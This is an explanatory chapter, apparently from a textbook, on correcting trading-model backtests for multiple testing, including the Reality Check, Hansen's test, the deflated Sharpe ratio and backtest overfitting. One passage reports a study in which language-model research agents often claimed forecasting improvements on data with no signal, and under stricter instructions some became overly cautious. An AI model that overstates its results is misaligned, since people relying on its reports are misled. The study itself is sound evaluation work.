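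The same applies to comparisons with a benchmark. Four of Gu and colleagues' five networks beat the regression that uses three characteristics, with test statistics from 2.11 to 2.36, which would be significant for a single planned comparison. Gu and colleagues also report a stricter threshold of 2.64, which allows for 12 comparisons, and none of the four networks passes it.

A forecaster who picks the best of several networks on the validation period can still use an ordinary p-value if they test that network only once, on later data, against a benchmark chosen in advance.

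## Testing the winner of a search

After a search, a forecaster often has only a few months of unused data left, too few to test the winning network separately. The forecaster must then test it on the same data used to select it, and correct the p-value for the search.

The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, multiplies the winner's p-value by the number of candidates. If the best of ten networks has a p-value of 0.01 against the benchmark, the corrected value is 0.10. This is safe because the chance that at least one of ten things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. The stricter threshold of 2.64 that Gu and colleagues report uses this correction.

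The Bonferroni correction is almost exact for independent candidates but much too strict for similar ones. With 100 independent networks, the winner needs a test statistic of about 3.28 to be significant at the 5% level, and the Bonferroni threshold is 3.29. If every pair of statistics has a correlation of 0.9, a threshold of about 2.4 would be enough, but the Bonferroni threshold is still 3.29.

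### White's Reality Check

Halbert White, whose 1988 network for IBM shares had failed on new data, later developed a test that allows for this similarity. In *A Reality Check for Data Snooping* (2000), White starts with how much better each candidate *k* did than the benchmark in each period *t* of the test data. For squared errors, with 0 standing for the benchmark, this is

$$f_{k,t} = e_{0,t}^2 - e_{k,t}^2$$

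For trading strategies, *f* can be the difference in returns. The null hypothesis is that even the best candidate is no better than the benchmark, and the test statistic is the best candidate's average lead over *n* periods, multiplied by √*n*:

$$H_0: \max_k E[f_k] \le 0, \qquad V = \max_k \sqrt{n}\,\bar f_k$$

The largest of many correlated averages does not follow any standard distribution, so White approximates its distribution by resampling the test period. The method is the stationary bootstrap, which Dimitris Politis and Joseph Romano proposed in 1994:

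1. Choose a probability *q*, such as 0.1, and draw a first date at random from the test period.
2. With probability *q*, draw another date at random. Otherwise take the date after the last one drawn, going back to the start of the period after its final date.
3. Repeat step 2 until there are *n* dates.
4. Calculate every candidate's average lead over these dates.
5. Repeat the whole process 500 or 1,000 times.

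Each resample draws dates in blocks with an average length of 1/*q*, which keeps most neighboring dates together and preserves the dependence between them. Every candidate gets the same dates, so two similar networks do well by chance in the same resamples.

The resampled averages cluster around the averages in the real data, luck included. To find out what would happen if no candidate were better than the benchmark, the forecaster subtracts each candidate's real average from its resampled one. This step is called recentring. For resample *i*,

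$$V^*_i = \max_k \sqrt{n}\,\big(\bar f^*_{k,i} - \bar f_k\big)$$

The p-value is the share of resamples in which *V*\* is larger than *V*.

### A calculation by hand

Suppose a forecaster has compared two networks with a benchmark over six months. The table gives their invented monthly leads in squared error.

| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Month 5 | Month 6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
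| Network A | 4 | −1 | 3 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 1.0 |
| Network B | 0 | 2 | −3 | 4 | −1 | 1 | 0.5 |

A is the winner, with an average lead of 1.0. The factor √*n* is the same for the real data and the resamples, so the forecaster can leave it out. With *q* = 0.5, five resamples might look like this:

| Resample | Months drawn | A's average minus 1.0 | B's average minus 0.5 | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
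| 1 | 3, 4, 1, 2, 6, 1 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 5, 6, 1, 5, 3, 4 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 2, 4, 5, 6, 4, 2 | −1.33 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3, 1, 5, 6 | 0.67 | −0.67 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 3, 1, 3, 4, 5, 1 | 1.67 | −1.00 | 1.67 |

The first resample started with months 3 and 4, jumped to months 1 and 2, jumped to month 6 and then went back to month 1.

The last column exceeds 1.0 in two of the five resamples, so the p-value is 0.4. If A had been the only candidate, only resample 5 would have exceeded 1.0, and the p-value would have been 0.2. Bonferroni also gives 0.4 here, because A and B do well by chance in different months. If B had been a near copy of A, only resample 5 would have exceeded 1.0 for either of them, so the Reality Check p-value would have stayed at about 0.2, while Bonferroni would still have given 0.4.

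### Adding candidates as the search continues

A forecaster who tries another network does not have to start the test again. The new candidate either raises the maximum or leaves it alone:

$$V_k = \max\big(\sqrt{n}\,\bar f_k,\; V_{k-1}\big), \qquad V^*_{k,i} = \max\big(\sqrt{n}(\bar f^*_{k,i} - \bar f_k),\; V^*_{k-1,i}\big)$$

Suppose network C has monthly leads of 1, −2, −1, 0, 5 and 0, which average 0.5. A still wins. In the same five resamples, C's recentred averages are −0.67, 1.17, −0.33, 0.17 and 0.33. The maximum in resample 2 rises from 0.50 to 1.17, so three of the five maxima now exceed 1.0 and A's p-value rises to 0.6.

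To continue the search, the forecaster needs only the best result so far, one number for each resample, and the dates drawn, and can discard the earlier networks' forecasts. White also shows that the forecaster does not have to refit the models for each resample if, roughly speaking, fitting and testing use the same measure or the test period is short compared with the training period. For networks, this saves a great deal of computing.

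### 3,654 models of the S&P 500

White's own example forecasts the daily return of the S&P 500 for 758 days from June 1991 to May 1994. The candidates are linear regressions, not networks. Each uses three of 29 indicators popular with traders, such as recent price changes and differences between moving averages. There are 3,654 such combinations. The benchmark is a regression with only a constant. White used 500 resamples with *q* = 0.5.

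| Measure | Best model | Benchmark | p-value if tested alone | Reality Check p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical forecast error | 0.637% | 0.641% | 0.107 | 0.367 |
| Direction correct | 54.7% | 50.8% | 0.0036 | 0.204 |

Different models won on the two measures. The winner on direction has a p-value of 0.0036 when tested alone, but a search this long produces a lead as large by luck about one time in five. Bonferroni would multiply 0.0036 by the number of models, 3,654, and give the highest possible p-value, 1. The Reality Check raises the p-value about as much as a correction for 63 independent tests would, since 1 − 0.9964⁶³ is 0.20.

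White also plotted how the p-value changed as the search went on. It dropped whenever the search found a better model and rose slowly in between, with long flat stretches because so many of the forecasts were alike. The order of the models was arbitrary, so only the final value matters.

White briefly explains how to apply the test to a neural network. A forecaster can fit networks of several sizes, find the best size on held-out data, and then test whether that network truly improves on one with no hidden units, which is a linear regression. Every size tried counts as a candidate, and the regression is the benchmark. If the forecaster keeps the fitted weights fixed during the held-out period, the result applies to those fitted networks. Fixing the weights also largely avoids the problem of a network that contains its benchmark, because the two fitted forecasts differ.

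### Poor candidates and Hansen's test

Peter Hansen pointed out in 2005 that adding poor candidates makes the Reality Check less likely to detect a good one. Suppose the search also includes network D, with monthly leads of 0, −8, −10, −12, −20 and −10. It never beats the benchmark, and its average lead is −10. Recentring adds 10 to each of its resampled averages, as though D were as good as the benchmark but very erratic. The recentred averages are 3.33, −2.00, −1.67, 2.00 and 1.33. The maximum across the networks now exceeds 1.0 in all five resamples, so A's p-value rises from 0.6 to 1.0, which is higher than the 0.8 that Bonferroni would give.

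Hansen's test of superior predictive ability, often shortened to SPA, changes two things. It divides each candidate's average lead by its standard error, so that erratic candidates do not dominate the maximum. It also fully recentres a candidate only if the resulting test statistic is above

$$-\sqrt{2\ln\ln n}$$

which is about −1.9 for 360 months and −1.1 for six. D's statistic is −3.8, so it keeps its average of −10 in the resamples and never comes first. Leaving the scaling aside, A's p-value goes back to 0.6. A search among networks often includes some whose training failed, so this repair is useful there.

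### Finding every candidate that beats the benchmark

The Reality Check and Hansen's test check only whether any network in the search beats the benchmark. A forecaster who wants to average several good networks also needs to know which ones do. *Stepwise Multiple Testing as Formalized Data Snooping* (Romano and Wolf, 2005) gives a method for finding them in steps. The forecaster uses resampling to set a threshold for the largest test statistic among all the candidates, and accepts every candidate whose statistic exceeds it. The forecaster then recomputes the threshold for the remaining candidates, which lowers it, so more of them may pass. This repeats until no more do. In large samples, the method keeps below a chosen level the chance of accepting even one candidate that is no better than the benchmark.

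Suppose ten independent networks have test statistics of 3.2, 3.0, 2.7 and 2.5, with the other six below 1. The threshold for ten candidates at the 5% level is 2.57, so three networks pass. The threshold for the remaining seven is 2.44, so the network with 2.5 also passes, though a single-step test would have missed it. The threshold for the last six is 2.39, and none of them passes.

Sture Holm's 1979 method also works in steps, but it uses Bonferroni thresholds. Romano and Wolf's resampling allows for correlation between the candidates, which makes it considerably more powerful than Bonferroni's or Holm's correction, according to *The Romano-Wolf Multiple Hypothesis Correction in Stata*.

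### The model confidence set

All these methods need a benchmark, but a forecaster may instead want to know which candidates could plausibly be the best of the group. Hansen, Lunde and Nason (2011), in *The Model Confidence Set*, propose a procedure that starts with all the candidates and tests whether they are equally good. If the test rejects this, the forecaster drops the worst candidate and tests the rest again, until the test no longer rejects. The remaining set contains the best candidate with a chosen probability, such as 90%. Hansen and colleagues compare the set to a confidence interval because it contains fewer models when the data are more informative.

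A common test statistic is the largest gap between any two candidates, divided by its standard error, with a threshold set by resampling. *Realized Tail-Risk Conditional Autoregressive Expectile Models* (2026), which forecasts extreme losses, uses this statistic with 5,000 resamples. It reports a 90% set, which keeps models with p-values of at least 0.10, and a smaller 75% set, which keeps those with p-values of at least 0.25.

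Gu and colleagues' five networks would almost certainly all stay in such a set, because the largest test statistic for any pair was 1.04. A forecaster could then average the five instead of picking one. But staying in the set means only that the test did not rule a network out as the best. Ten worthless networks would usually all stay in it, and a very erratic network can stay because its results are too noisy to show that it is worse.

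### Recent tests of forecasting models

*Benchmarking Deep Time Series Models for Equity Portfolios* (Zhang, Cheng and Leung, 2026) compared 15 models that ranked US stocks by expected next-day return. Twelve were neural networks and three were simpler statistical models. The test ran for 1,197 days, from March 2020 to December 2024. The 90% confidence set contained seven models before trading costs and three after costs of 0.2% per trade. The table shows the nine models with the highest Sharpe ratios before costs, except for one that was in neither set.

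| Model | Sharpe ratio before costs | In the 90% set | Sharpe ratio after costs | In the 90% set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalized linear regression | 3.88 | Yes | 0.60 | No |
| Ordinary linear regression | 2.48 | No | −2.32 | No |
| LSTM | 0.98 | Yes | 0.60 | Yes |
| TransEnc-8 | 0.71 | Yes | 0.48 | Yes |
| TransEnc-10 | 0.61 | Yes | 0.35 | Yes |
| PatchTST-8 | 0.49 | No | −0.09 | No |
| GRU | 0.28 | Yes | −0.55 | No |
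| TSMixer-10 | 0.19 | Yes | −0.65 | No |
| TSMixer-8 | −0.12 | Yes | −0.92 | No |

A place in these sets is weak evidence that a model is worth using. Before costs, the set included TSMixer-8, which lost money, but not ordinary regression, which had the second-highest Sharpe ratio. Noise may explain this. TSMixer-8's returns were twice as volatile, and the two regressions probably made such similar trades that the test could easily detect even a modest gap between them. After costs, penalized regression and the LSTM had the same Sharpe ratio, but only the LSTM stayed in the set. The slightly wider 95% set also included TSMixer-8, despite its Sharpe ratio of −0.92. The test covers only one trained version of each network, so it does not account for the effect of the seed.

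*A decomposition-integration framework coupling singular spectrum analysis with a volatility-adaptive LSTM* (2026) reports a much clearer result. Its network was the only model left in the set on each of the five datasets, with a p-value of 1.000 each time. The p-value adds no evidence, because the procedure always assigns 1 to the last remaining model. The network also forecasts prices rather than returns. The test can correct only for the models that the researchers put into it, not for earlier versions that they tried and dropped.

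*Forecast-to-Fill* (2025) applied the Reality Check and Hansen's test to 64 settings of a gold futures trading rule that does not use a neural network. With 800 resamples, Hansen's test gave a p-value of 0.000, meaning below about 0.001. The paper concludes that this effectively rules out chance. The result is strong evidence that the best setting's performance was not just luck from choosing among the 64, but the test cannot correct for choices that all 64 share, such as trading gold in 2015–2025, or detect leakage.

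### A century of trading rules

The Reality Check became widely known through *Data-Snooping, Technical Trading Rule Performance, and the Bootstrap* (Sullivan, Timmermann and White, 1998), a study of simple rules for timing the market. William Brock, Josef Lakonishok and Blake LeBaron had reported in 1992 that all 26 of the rules they tried on the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large US companies, beat holding cash from 1897 to 1986. Sullivan, Timmermann and White suspected that these rules were famous because investors had forgotten the ones that failed. They drew up 7,846 rules that investors might have tried, such as buying when the index rises above its recent average, and tested the best one in a way that allowed for the search through all of them.

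On the Dow, the best rule's return remained significant after the correction, with a p-value below 0.002. The rule compared the index with its five-day average and earned 17.2% a year before costs from 1897 to 1996, while the index rose 4.3% a year. But it traded about 63 times a year, and a cost of 0.27% per trade would have eliminated its profit. When Sullivan and colleagues delayed every trade by a day, in case some closing prices were out of date, the best rule's return fell to 7.8% but was still significant.

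The rule then stopped working. An investor who picked it at the end of 1986 would have earned 2.8% a year over the next ten years, a return with a p-value of 0.32 even without any correction.

Tests on S&P 500 futures, which are cheap to trade, did not support the rules. From 1984 to 1996, the best of the 7,846 rules earned almost 10% a year, with a p-value of 0.04 when tested alone and 0.90 after the correction. When Sullivan and colleagues chose the winner by Sharpe ratio instead, the correction raised the p-value from below 0.002 to 0.99.

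That second correction looks too severe. It raised the p-value from 0.002 to 0.99, which would take about 2,300 independent tests. The first correction used the same rules and days, but raised the p-value from 0.04 to 0.90, which would take only about 56. Rules that seldom trade can have very erratic Sharpe ratios, so a few of them probably dominated the maximum. Hansen's scaling was later meant to fix this problem. The result for average returns is more reliable.

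### Trials that nobody counted

These tests need the results of every candidate, including those the forecaster abandoned. In the hand calculation, leaving out network C would lower A's p-value from 0.6 to 0.4. White's method needs little storage for this record, only one number per resample. Sullivan and colleagues add that a missing candidate matters only if it would not have won and its results are largely unrelated to those of the candidates in the test. Losing the records of a few seeds therefore does little harm, but leaving out a whole type of network could do a lot.

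AI agents that run their own searches make this problem more pressing. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, Liu (2026) gave four agents simulated monthly returns and eight possible predictors, and asked each to build a model and judge whether it would forecast better than the average past return. In 110 datasets with no signal, the agents predicted an improvement in 16% to 44% of cases. A regression test with Holm's correction found a false signal in 8%. Liu then told three of the agents to predict an improvement only if the result was significant at the 5% level after allowing for every model they had evaluated. Their false positive rates fell to between 0% and 3%.

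The forecaster's records cannot include what other people tried on the same data. White suggests that researchers could continue each other's searches by sharing the resampled dates and the maxima, without revealing their models. They would all have to use the same data, benchmark, test period and measure, which studies of return-forecasting networks rarely do. Sullivan and colleagues instead drew up a list of rules to stand in for a century of other people's searches. A forecaster could do the same by training a wide range of published network designs, but this would be very expensive, and the p-value would depend on how closely the list resembled what others had tried.

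### Changing markets

The stationary bootstrap assumes that the whole test period comes from one unchanging process. A low corrected p-value is therefore evidence that a network's past success was probably not luck, but not that the success will continue. Sullivan and colleagues divided 1897–1986 into four periods, and the rule with the highest average return in each period passed the Reality Check. Yet the five-day rule, the best over the full 90 years, failed in the next ten.

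Sullivan and colleagues consider three explanations for the failure. The first is that the crash of October 1987 made the later years unusual, but leaving out 1987 did not change the result. The second, which they think unlikely, is that the rule came from an even larger search than the one they reconstructed. The third is that the rule did work until markets became cheaper to trade in and more efficient. If so, the test result was correct about the past, and only later data could have revealed the change.

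### Useful networks that fail the test

Correcting for a long search also makes a good network harder to recognize. Suppose a network has a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5, and the forecaster tests at the 5% level whether the ratio is above zero. The table shows the chance that the network passes.

| Search | Threshold | With ten years of data | With 30 years of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 1.64 | 47% | 86% |
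| 100 networks with correlations of 0.9 | 2.37 | 21% | 64% |
| 100 independent networks | 3.28 | 4% | 29% |

Liu's simulations also show that stricter testing misses more real predictors. When one predictor truly explained 1% of the variation in returns, the regression test detected it in 56% of datasets, even with 700 months of data. Without the instruction to count every model, Claude Opus 5.5 detected the predictor in 74% of datasets, GPT-6.1 Terra in 71% and GPT-6.1 Sol in 59%. With it, Opus detected the predictor in 45%, Terra in 15% and Sol in only 6%. Some of this loss was unavoidable, because reducing false positives also reduces detection. A regression test about as strict as Opus under the instruction would have detected the predictor in 39% of datasets. But a regression test with a 1% false-positive rate would still have detected it in about 25%, so Sol and Terra were more cautious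 than they needed to be.

Forecasters can recover some of this power by using methods that allow for correlation, by leaving out candidates for reasons unrelated to their test results, and by averaging over seeds so that each architecture counts once. Failing the test does not prove that a network is useless. A p-value of 0.20 means that luck alone would produce a winner at least this good about one time in five. An investor choosing between the network and the benchmark may still reasonably prefer the network, particularly if it costs little more to use, but should not expect it to match its past performance.

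## Correcting a backtest for the size of the search

The Reality Check requires every candidate's results, or at least the running maxima that White's method stores. A forecaster who kept only the selected network's returns and the number of networks tried can still correct that network's Sharpe ratio. Bailey and López de Prado (2014) proposed the usual correction in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*.

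### The deflated Sharpe ratio

The calculation starts with the Sharpe ratio that the best of *N* strategies without skill would show on average. *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026), a study of trading strategies devised by language models, gives a formula for this luck threshold. With its constants rounded, the formula is

$$SR_0 \approx \sqrt{V}\,\Big[0.423\,z(1 - 1/N) + 0.577\,z(1 - 0.368/N)\Big]$$

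Here *N* is the number of independent trials, *V* is the variance of their Sharpe ratios, and *z*(*p*) is the value that a standard normal draw stays below with probability *p*. For example, *z*(0.99) is 2.33. The term in brackets approximates the expected maximum of *N* standard normal draws. For 100 draws it gives 2.53, compared with an exact value of 2.51.

The deflated Sharpe ratio then compares the winner's lead over this threshold with its standard error:

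$$DSR = \Phi\left(\frac{(SR - SR_0)\sqrt{T-1}}{\sqrt{1-\gamma_3\,SR+\frac{\gamma_4-1}{4}SR^2}}\right)$$

*T* is the number of returns, and Φ is the chance that a standard normal draw falls below the value in brackets. The skewness γ₃ is negative if large losses are more common than large gains, and the kurtosis γ₄ is 3 for normal returns and higher if extreme returns are more common. Both Sharpe ratios are per period, so they are monthly if the returns are monthly. The result lies between zero and one, and 0.95 is a common pass mark.

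Suppose the best of the 100 independent networks has an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.0 over 120 months, with normal returns. Its monthly ratio is 1/√12 = 0.289. For networks without skill, √*V* is about 1/√120 = 0.091, so the threshold is 2.53 × 0.091 = 0.231 a month, or 0.80 a year. The denominator of the test statistic is 1.02. Without a correction, the statistic is 0.289 × √119/1.02 = 3.09, with a p-value of 0.001. Subtracting the threshold reduces it to (0.289 − 0.231) × √119/1.02 = 0.62, and the deflated Sharpe ratio is Φ(0.62) = 0.73.

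| Independent networks tried | Luck threshold (annual) | Deflated Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.999 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| 1,000 | 1.03 | 0.46 |
| 10,000 | 1.22 | 0.25 |

This winner reaches 0.95 only if the forecaster tried eight independent networks or fewer. The shape of the returns matters much less here than the number of networks. With a skewness of −1 and a kurtosis of 6, the result for 100 networks falls only from 0.73 to 0.70.

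The 0.73 is one minus the p-value of a test of whether the network's true Sharpe ratio exceeds the luck threshold of 0.80. People often misread it as the probability that the true ratio exceeds that threshold. It is also not the probability that the network has any skill, since a network with a true ratio of 0.5 would be well worth having but would seldom pass the test.

The 0.95 threshold is also stricter than an ordinary 5% test. *Backtesting* describes a more direct correction, which converts the Sharpe ratio to a t-ratio and adjusts it for the number of tests. In the example, the chance that the best of 100 networks without skill would do as well as the winner is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.10. The deflated Sharpe ratio implies 0.27 instead, because it compares the winner with the average best result expected from luck and then also allows for sampling error. To reach a deflated Sharpe ratio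 of 0.95, the winner would need an annual Sharpe ratio of about 1.34, which luck alone would produce in well under 1% of such searches.

Neither number estimates how the network will perform later, a separate problem that Pav studied. If the true ratios have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.2, as in the earlier example, shrinkage gives this winner an expected true ratio of 0.29.

### Which trials to count

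The formula needs both *N* and *V*, and a mistake in *V* can distort the result more. *Equity Strategy Backtesting* (Santoni, Jouanne and Scullin, 2026) describes such a mistake in the software of Minerva, a platform for developing trading strategies. When the software lacked the other trials' Sharpe ratios, it defaulted to an annual variance of 1, which is right for a one-year backtest but ten times too high for a ten-year one. In the 100-network example, that would raise the threshold from 0.80 to 2.53 and cut the deflated ratio to nearly zero. The team changed the default variance to one divided by the number of years. In their simulations, this raised the share of genuine strategies that passed from 1% to 41%, and still no worthless strategy passed.

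When *V* is estimated from the trials themselves, real differences in skill raise the estimate. With the true ratios spread out as above, the variance is 0.14 instead of 0.10, the threshold rises to 0.95 and the deflated ratio falls to 0.57. Santoni and colleagues tried estimating *V* separately for each search but dropped the idea because the result no longer distinguished families of strategies with real skill from those without.

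Correlation between trials also affects the correction. If the 100 networks have a correlation of 0.9, the effective number of candidates is just under three and the threshold is about 0.27. Alternatively, the forecaster can keep *N* at 100 and use the variance of the 100 measured ratios, which is a tenth of what it would be without the correlation. This gives a threshold of 0.25. Using both the small *N* and the small *V* corrects twice for the correlation and gives a threshold of only 0.09.

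*Systematic Asset Allocation using Flexible Views for South African Markets* (2019) avoids this by sorting 2,304 trials into nine groups, calculating one Sharpe ratio for each group, and taking *V* from those nine ratios. The strategy's monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.09 was below the threshold of 0.11, and its deflated ratio over 179 months was 0.40. If all 2,304 trials had been counted as independent, with the same *V*, the deflated ratio would have been about 0.02. The strategy fails either way, but a forecaster with a better strategy could decide whether it passes by choosing how to group the trials.

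Often nobody knows how many trials there were, and the surest remedy is to record them from the start. In *What survives honest evaluation?*, every candidate goes through a single evaluation program, so the record is complete. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) had logged 545 trials when it tested its planned strategies. With only 139 test days, the luck threshold was a daily Sharpe ratio of 0.26, or about 4.1 annualized, and none of the strategies came close to it. When the history of trials is incomplete, a forecaster can follow *QuantCortex* (2026), which reports ordinary performance figures and labels them as conditional on the strategies in the study. A forecaster can also report the largest search that the winner would survive, which is eight independent networks in the example, and let readers judge whether the real search was that small.

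### The probability of backtest overfitting

A forecaster who kept every candidate's returns can also check whether choosing by past performance helped at all. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, estimate how often the winner on one half of the data falls below the median candidate on the other half:

1. Put the returns of all *N* candidates in a table, with a column for each candidate and a row for each period.
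2. Cut the rows into an even number of equal, unbroken blocks.
3. Take half of the blocks and find the candidate with the best score on them.
4. Rank this candidate among all *N* on the other half.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every possible half, and report the share of splits in which the winner fell below the median.

Sixteen blocks, which the paper recommends for most cases, give 12,870 splits, none of which requires retraining. For networks, the table should contain returns from walk-forward forecasts. If it contains returns from the training period instead, a network that memorized that period will do well in both halves.

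Suppose a forecaster has four networks and four blocks, with these invented average monthly returns in percent:

| | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Whole record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 4 | 1 | 2 | −2 | 1.25 |
| Network B | −2 | 3 | −2 | 3 | 0.50 |
| Network C | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.25 |
| Network D | −3 | −2 | 4 | 0 | −0.25 |

There are six ways to choose two blocks. The score here is the average return, since the method works with any measure.

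| Blocks used to choose | Winner | Its return there | Its return on the other blocks | Its rank there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | A | 2.5 | 0.0 | Third |
| 1 and 3 | A | 3.0 | −0.5 | Third |
| 1 and 4 | A | 1.0 | 1.5 | First |
| 2 and 3 | A | 1.5 | 1.0 | First |
| 2 and 4 | B | 3.0 | −2.0 | Fourth |
| 3 and 4 | D | 2.0 | −2.5 | Fourth |

The winner came third or fourth in four of the six splits, so the estimated probability of backtest overfitting is 0.67. Network A's lead over the whole record is therefore little reason to prefer it.

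A's returns in the two halves always add up to 2.5, so a higher return in one half means a lower return in the other. Bailey and colleagues plot the same pattern for Sharpe ratios and take it as a sign that overfitted strategies do worse later, but part of the decline follows arithmetically from splitting a fixed set of returns in two.

### How well the estimate works

Bailey and colleagues tested the method on simulated searches among 100 strategies, at most one of which was good. They rescaled every series so that its Sharpe ratio over the whole period was exactly zero, or exactly one or two for the good strategy. As a result, a worthless strategy that does well in one half of the period must do badly in the other, which need not happen with real returns. The last column of the table gives a rough calculation for ordinary random returns, where the stated Sharpe ratio is the strategy's true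 one.

| Annual Sharpe ratio of the best strategy | Days of data | Estimate in the paper | Expected with ordinary random returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | Nearly 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.7–0.8 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 2,000 | 0.4–0.5 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 0.1–0.2 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 0–0.04 | 0.05 |

The paper's estimates differed from the theoretical values by 2.1 percentage points on average and 9.9 at most, and were nearly always higher. But the theoretical values depend on the same rescaling. In an ordinary search among worthless networks, the network that wins on one half of the data ranks randomly on the other, so a result near 0.5 already means that choosing was useless. *Trained, Frozen, or Absent* found 53% for random strategies, which is consistent with this.

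In another test in the paper, which did not use rescaling, the researchers searched 8,800 trading rules that differed in the day of the month to enter, how long to hold, when to cut losses and whether to buy or sell short. On 1,000 days of random prices, the best rule had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27, which looked significant at the 1% level when tested alone, but the probability of overfitting was 55%. When they added a real monthly pattern to the prices, the best rule's Sharpe ratio rose only slightly, to 1.54, but the probability of overfitting fell to 13%.

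Most of the splits ignore the order of time. In the four-block example, only the first row uses earlier data to choose a network and later data to test it, and with 16 blocks only one split in 12,870 does. This matters less if the returns come from walk-forward forecasts, because then no network has trained on the future. Unbroken blocks also keep most days far from the other half, and Li showed that distance limits this kind of leakage. But if a network forecast well until 2000 and then stopped, most splits put some of its good years in both halves, so it looks reliable. Reporting the chronological split alongside the average would help to expose this.

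The result also depends on which candidates are in the table. Leaving out failed trials biases the estimate, and adding hopeless networks makes the winner look reliable because it easily beats the median. Bailey and colleagues advise including only configurations someone could reasonably have chosen. For a guided search, in which earlier results determine what to try next, they would include only the final result of each search. They also warn against using the estimate to pick a strategy, since the search could then overfit the estimate too.

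### Running the search where there is nothing to find

Neither method can detect leakage, because a network that has seen the future does well in every block and easily beats any luck threshold. Running the whole procedure on artificial returns, as in Nikolopoulos's leakage check, can catch some of it. The full audit uses five kinds of returns:

| Artificial returns | Fault they can expose |
|---|---|
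| Independent random noise | Selection bias |
| Noise that switches between calm and turbulent periods | Scaling that uses future volatility |
| Unpredictable values, observed through prices that bounce between buyers' and sellers' quotes | Trades with the wrong date, or at prices nobody could get |
| One common factor with an average return of zero, plus noise | Exposure to the factor mistaken for skill |
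| Noise in which volatile days follow volatile days | Faulty standard errors or risk adjustment |

In each environment, the procedure picks its winner on earlier data and calculates a test statistic for it on later data. The procedure fails the audit if this statistic is above the cutoff in any environment. Each cutoff is set at the 99th percentile of the statistics from many simulated runs, to keep the overall false alarm rate at 5%.

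Nikolopoulos takes these cutoffs from runs of the same procedure, but a procedure that leaks gets high statistics in all its runs, which raises its cutoff. It is safer to take the cutoff from a simple strategy known to have no leaks, or to check that the statistic exceeds 1.96, the threshold in Nikolopoulos's simulations, in about 5% of runs.

A procedure that passes then goes through the real data, where the audit measures the gap

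$$\Delta Z = Z_{\text{selection}} - Z_{\text{later}}$$

between the winner's test statistic in the selection data and in the later data, ignoring signs. The audit flags a gap that is above the 99th percentile of gaps in comparable simulations without a signal. With 100 random strategies the average gap was 1.97, so a real search of that size with a gap of 2 would escape the flag, although worthless networks typically produce just such a gap. The later statistic itself is the better guide to whether the winner has skill.

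Nikolopoulos gives the example of a neural network that traded a fund tracking the S&P 500. After 2015, it beat holding the fund by 0.39% a year before costs, with a p-value of 0.93. It was active on 69% of calm days and 89% of volatile ones. On 30 artificial series with no predictable returns, the same procedure was active on 69% of calm days and 79% of volatile ones, because volatile inputs pushed its scores past fixed trading thresholds more often. Greater activity on volatile days is therefore not, by itself, evidence of skill at timing volatile markets.

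Nikolopoulos calls the audit "a stress test, not a certification". A procedure that passes may still find nothing in real data, or find something too small to cover trading costs. Forecasters could also adjust a procedure until it passes, so Nikolopoulos suggests that an auditor draw the settings of the artificial markets at random and keep some of them private.

The test on later data can also miss real signals. In one simulation, a tenth of any daily move larger than one standard deviation carried over to the next day. The search detected this effect in 64% of ten-year histories. When only moves larger than three standard deviations carried over, it detected the effect in 5.6% of histories, about the rate expected by chance.

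Real markets also differ from artificial ones in ways that nobody thought to simulate. Testing a network that ranks thousands of stocks requires artificial stocks that move together and have realistic financial accounts. One alternative is to keep the real inputs and pair each month's inputs with all the stocks' returns from another, randomly chosen month. This preserves the way stocks move together, but it also preserves lasting differences between their average returns.

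Such runs can also solve the problem of counting trials. If software carries out the whole search, the forecaster can repeat it on 19 artificial histories that contain no signal. If the winner on the real history has a higher Sharpe ratio than the winners on all 19 artificial histories, the p-value is 1/20, or 0.05, and the forecaster doesn't need to estimate *N*, *V* or any correlation. This method requires 19 extra searches and still doesn't account for ideas that the forecaster dropped before writing the software.

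### When the methods disagree

| Method | What it measures | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Deflated Sharpe ratio | Whether the winner's record is better than luck would explain | The winner's returns, the number of trials and their variance |
| Probability of backtest overfitting | Whether picking the past winner beats picking a typical candidate | The returns of every candidate |
| Search on data without a signal | Whether the procedure finds profits that do not exist | A procedure that software can repeat |

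If a forecaster has 100 good networks that are nearly alike, the winner can have a deflated Sharpe ratio close to one while the probability of overfitting is close to 0.5. Both results are right, because the networks are good but choosing among them is pointless. The forecaster may as well average them.

The opposite happens if 99 networks lose money steadily and the last one earns a little. The last network wins in nearly every split, so the probability of overfitting is close to zero, but the network's Sharpe ratio may still be well below the luck threshold. The losing networks cause both results, because they lower the median that the winner has to beat and raise *V*, which raises the threshold. The forecaster then has good reason to prefer the last network to the others but little reason to invest in it.

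If both measures look excellent and the procedure also makes money on artificial noise, the likeliest explanation is leakage.

### One score for several tests

Santoni and colleagues combine several of these measures into the MinervaScore, a grade from 0 to 100 for the winner of a search. A strategy gets 80 or more only if it meets all five conditions:

- The deflated Sharpe ratio is at least 0.95.
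- The probability of backtest overfitting is at most 0.50.
- Hansen's test gives a p-value of at most 0.10.
- The record is long enough for the Sharpe ratio to be significantly above zero if the strategy had been the only candidate.
- A measure of how steady the results were across different periods, with weights that the team chose by judgment, is at least 0.60.

A score below 80 ranks the strategy among about 355,000 earlier backtests on the platform that also failed. A strong result on one measure therefore cannot offset a failure on another, though it could in a simple average.

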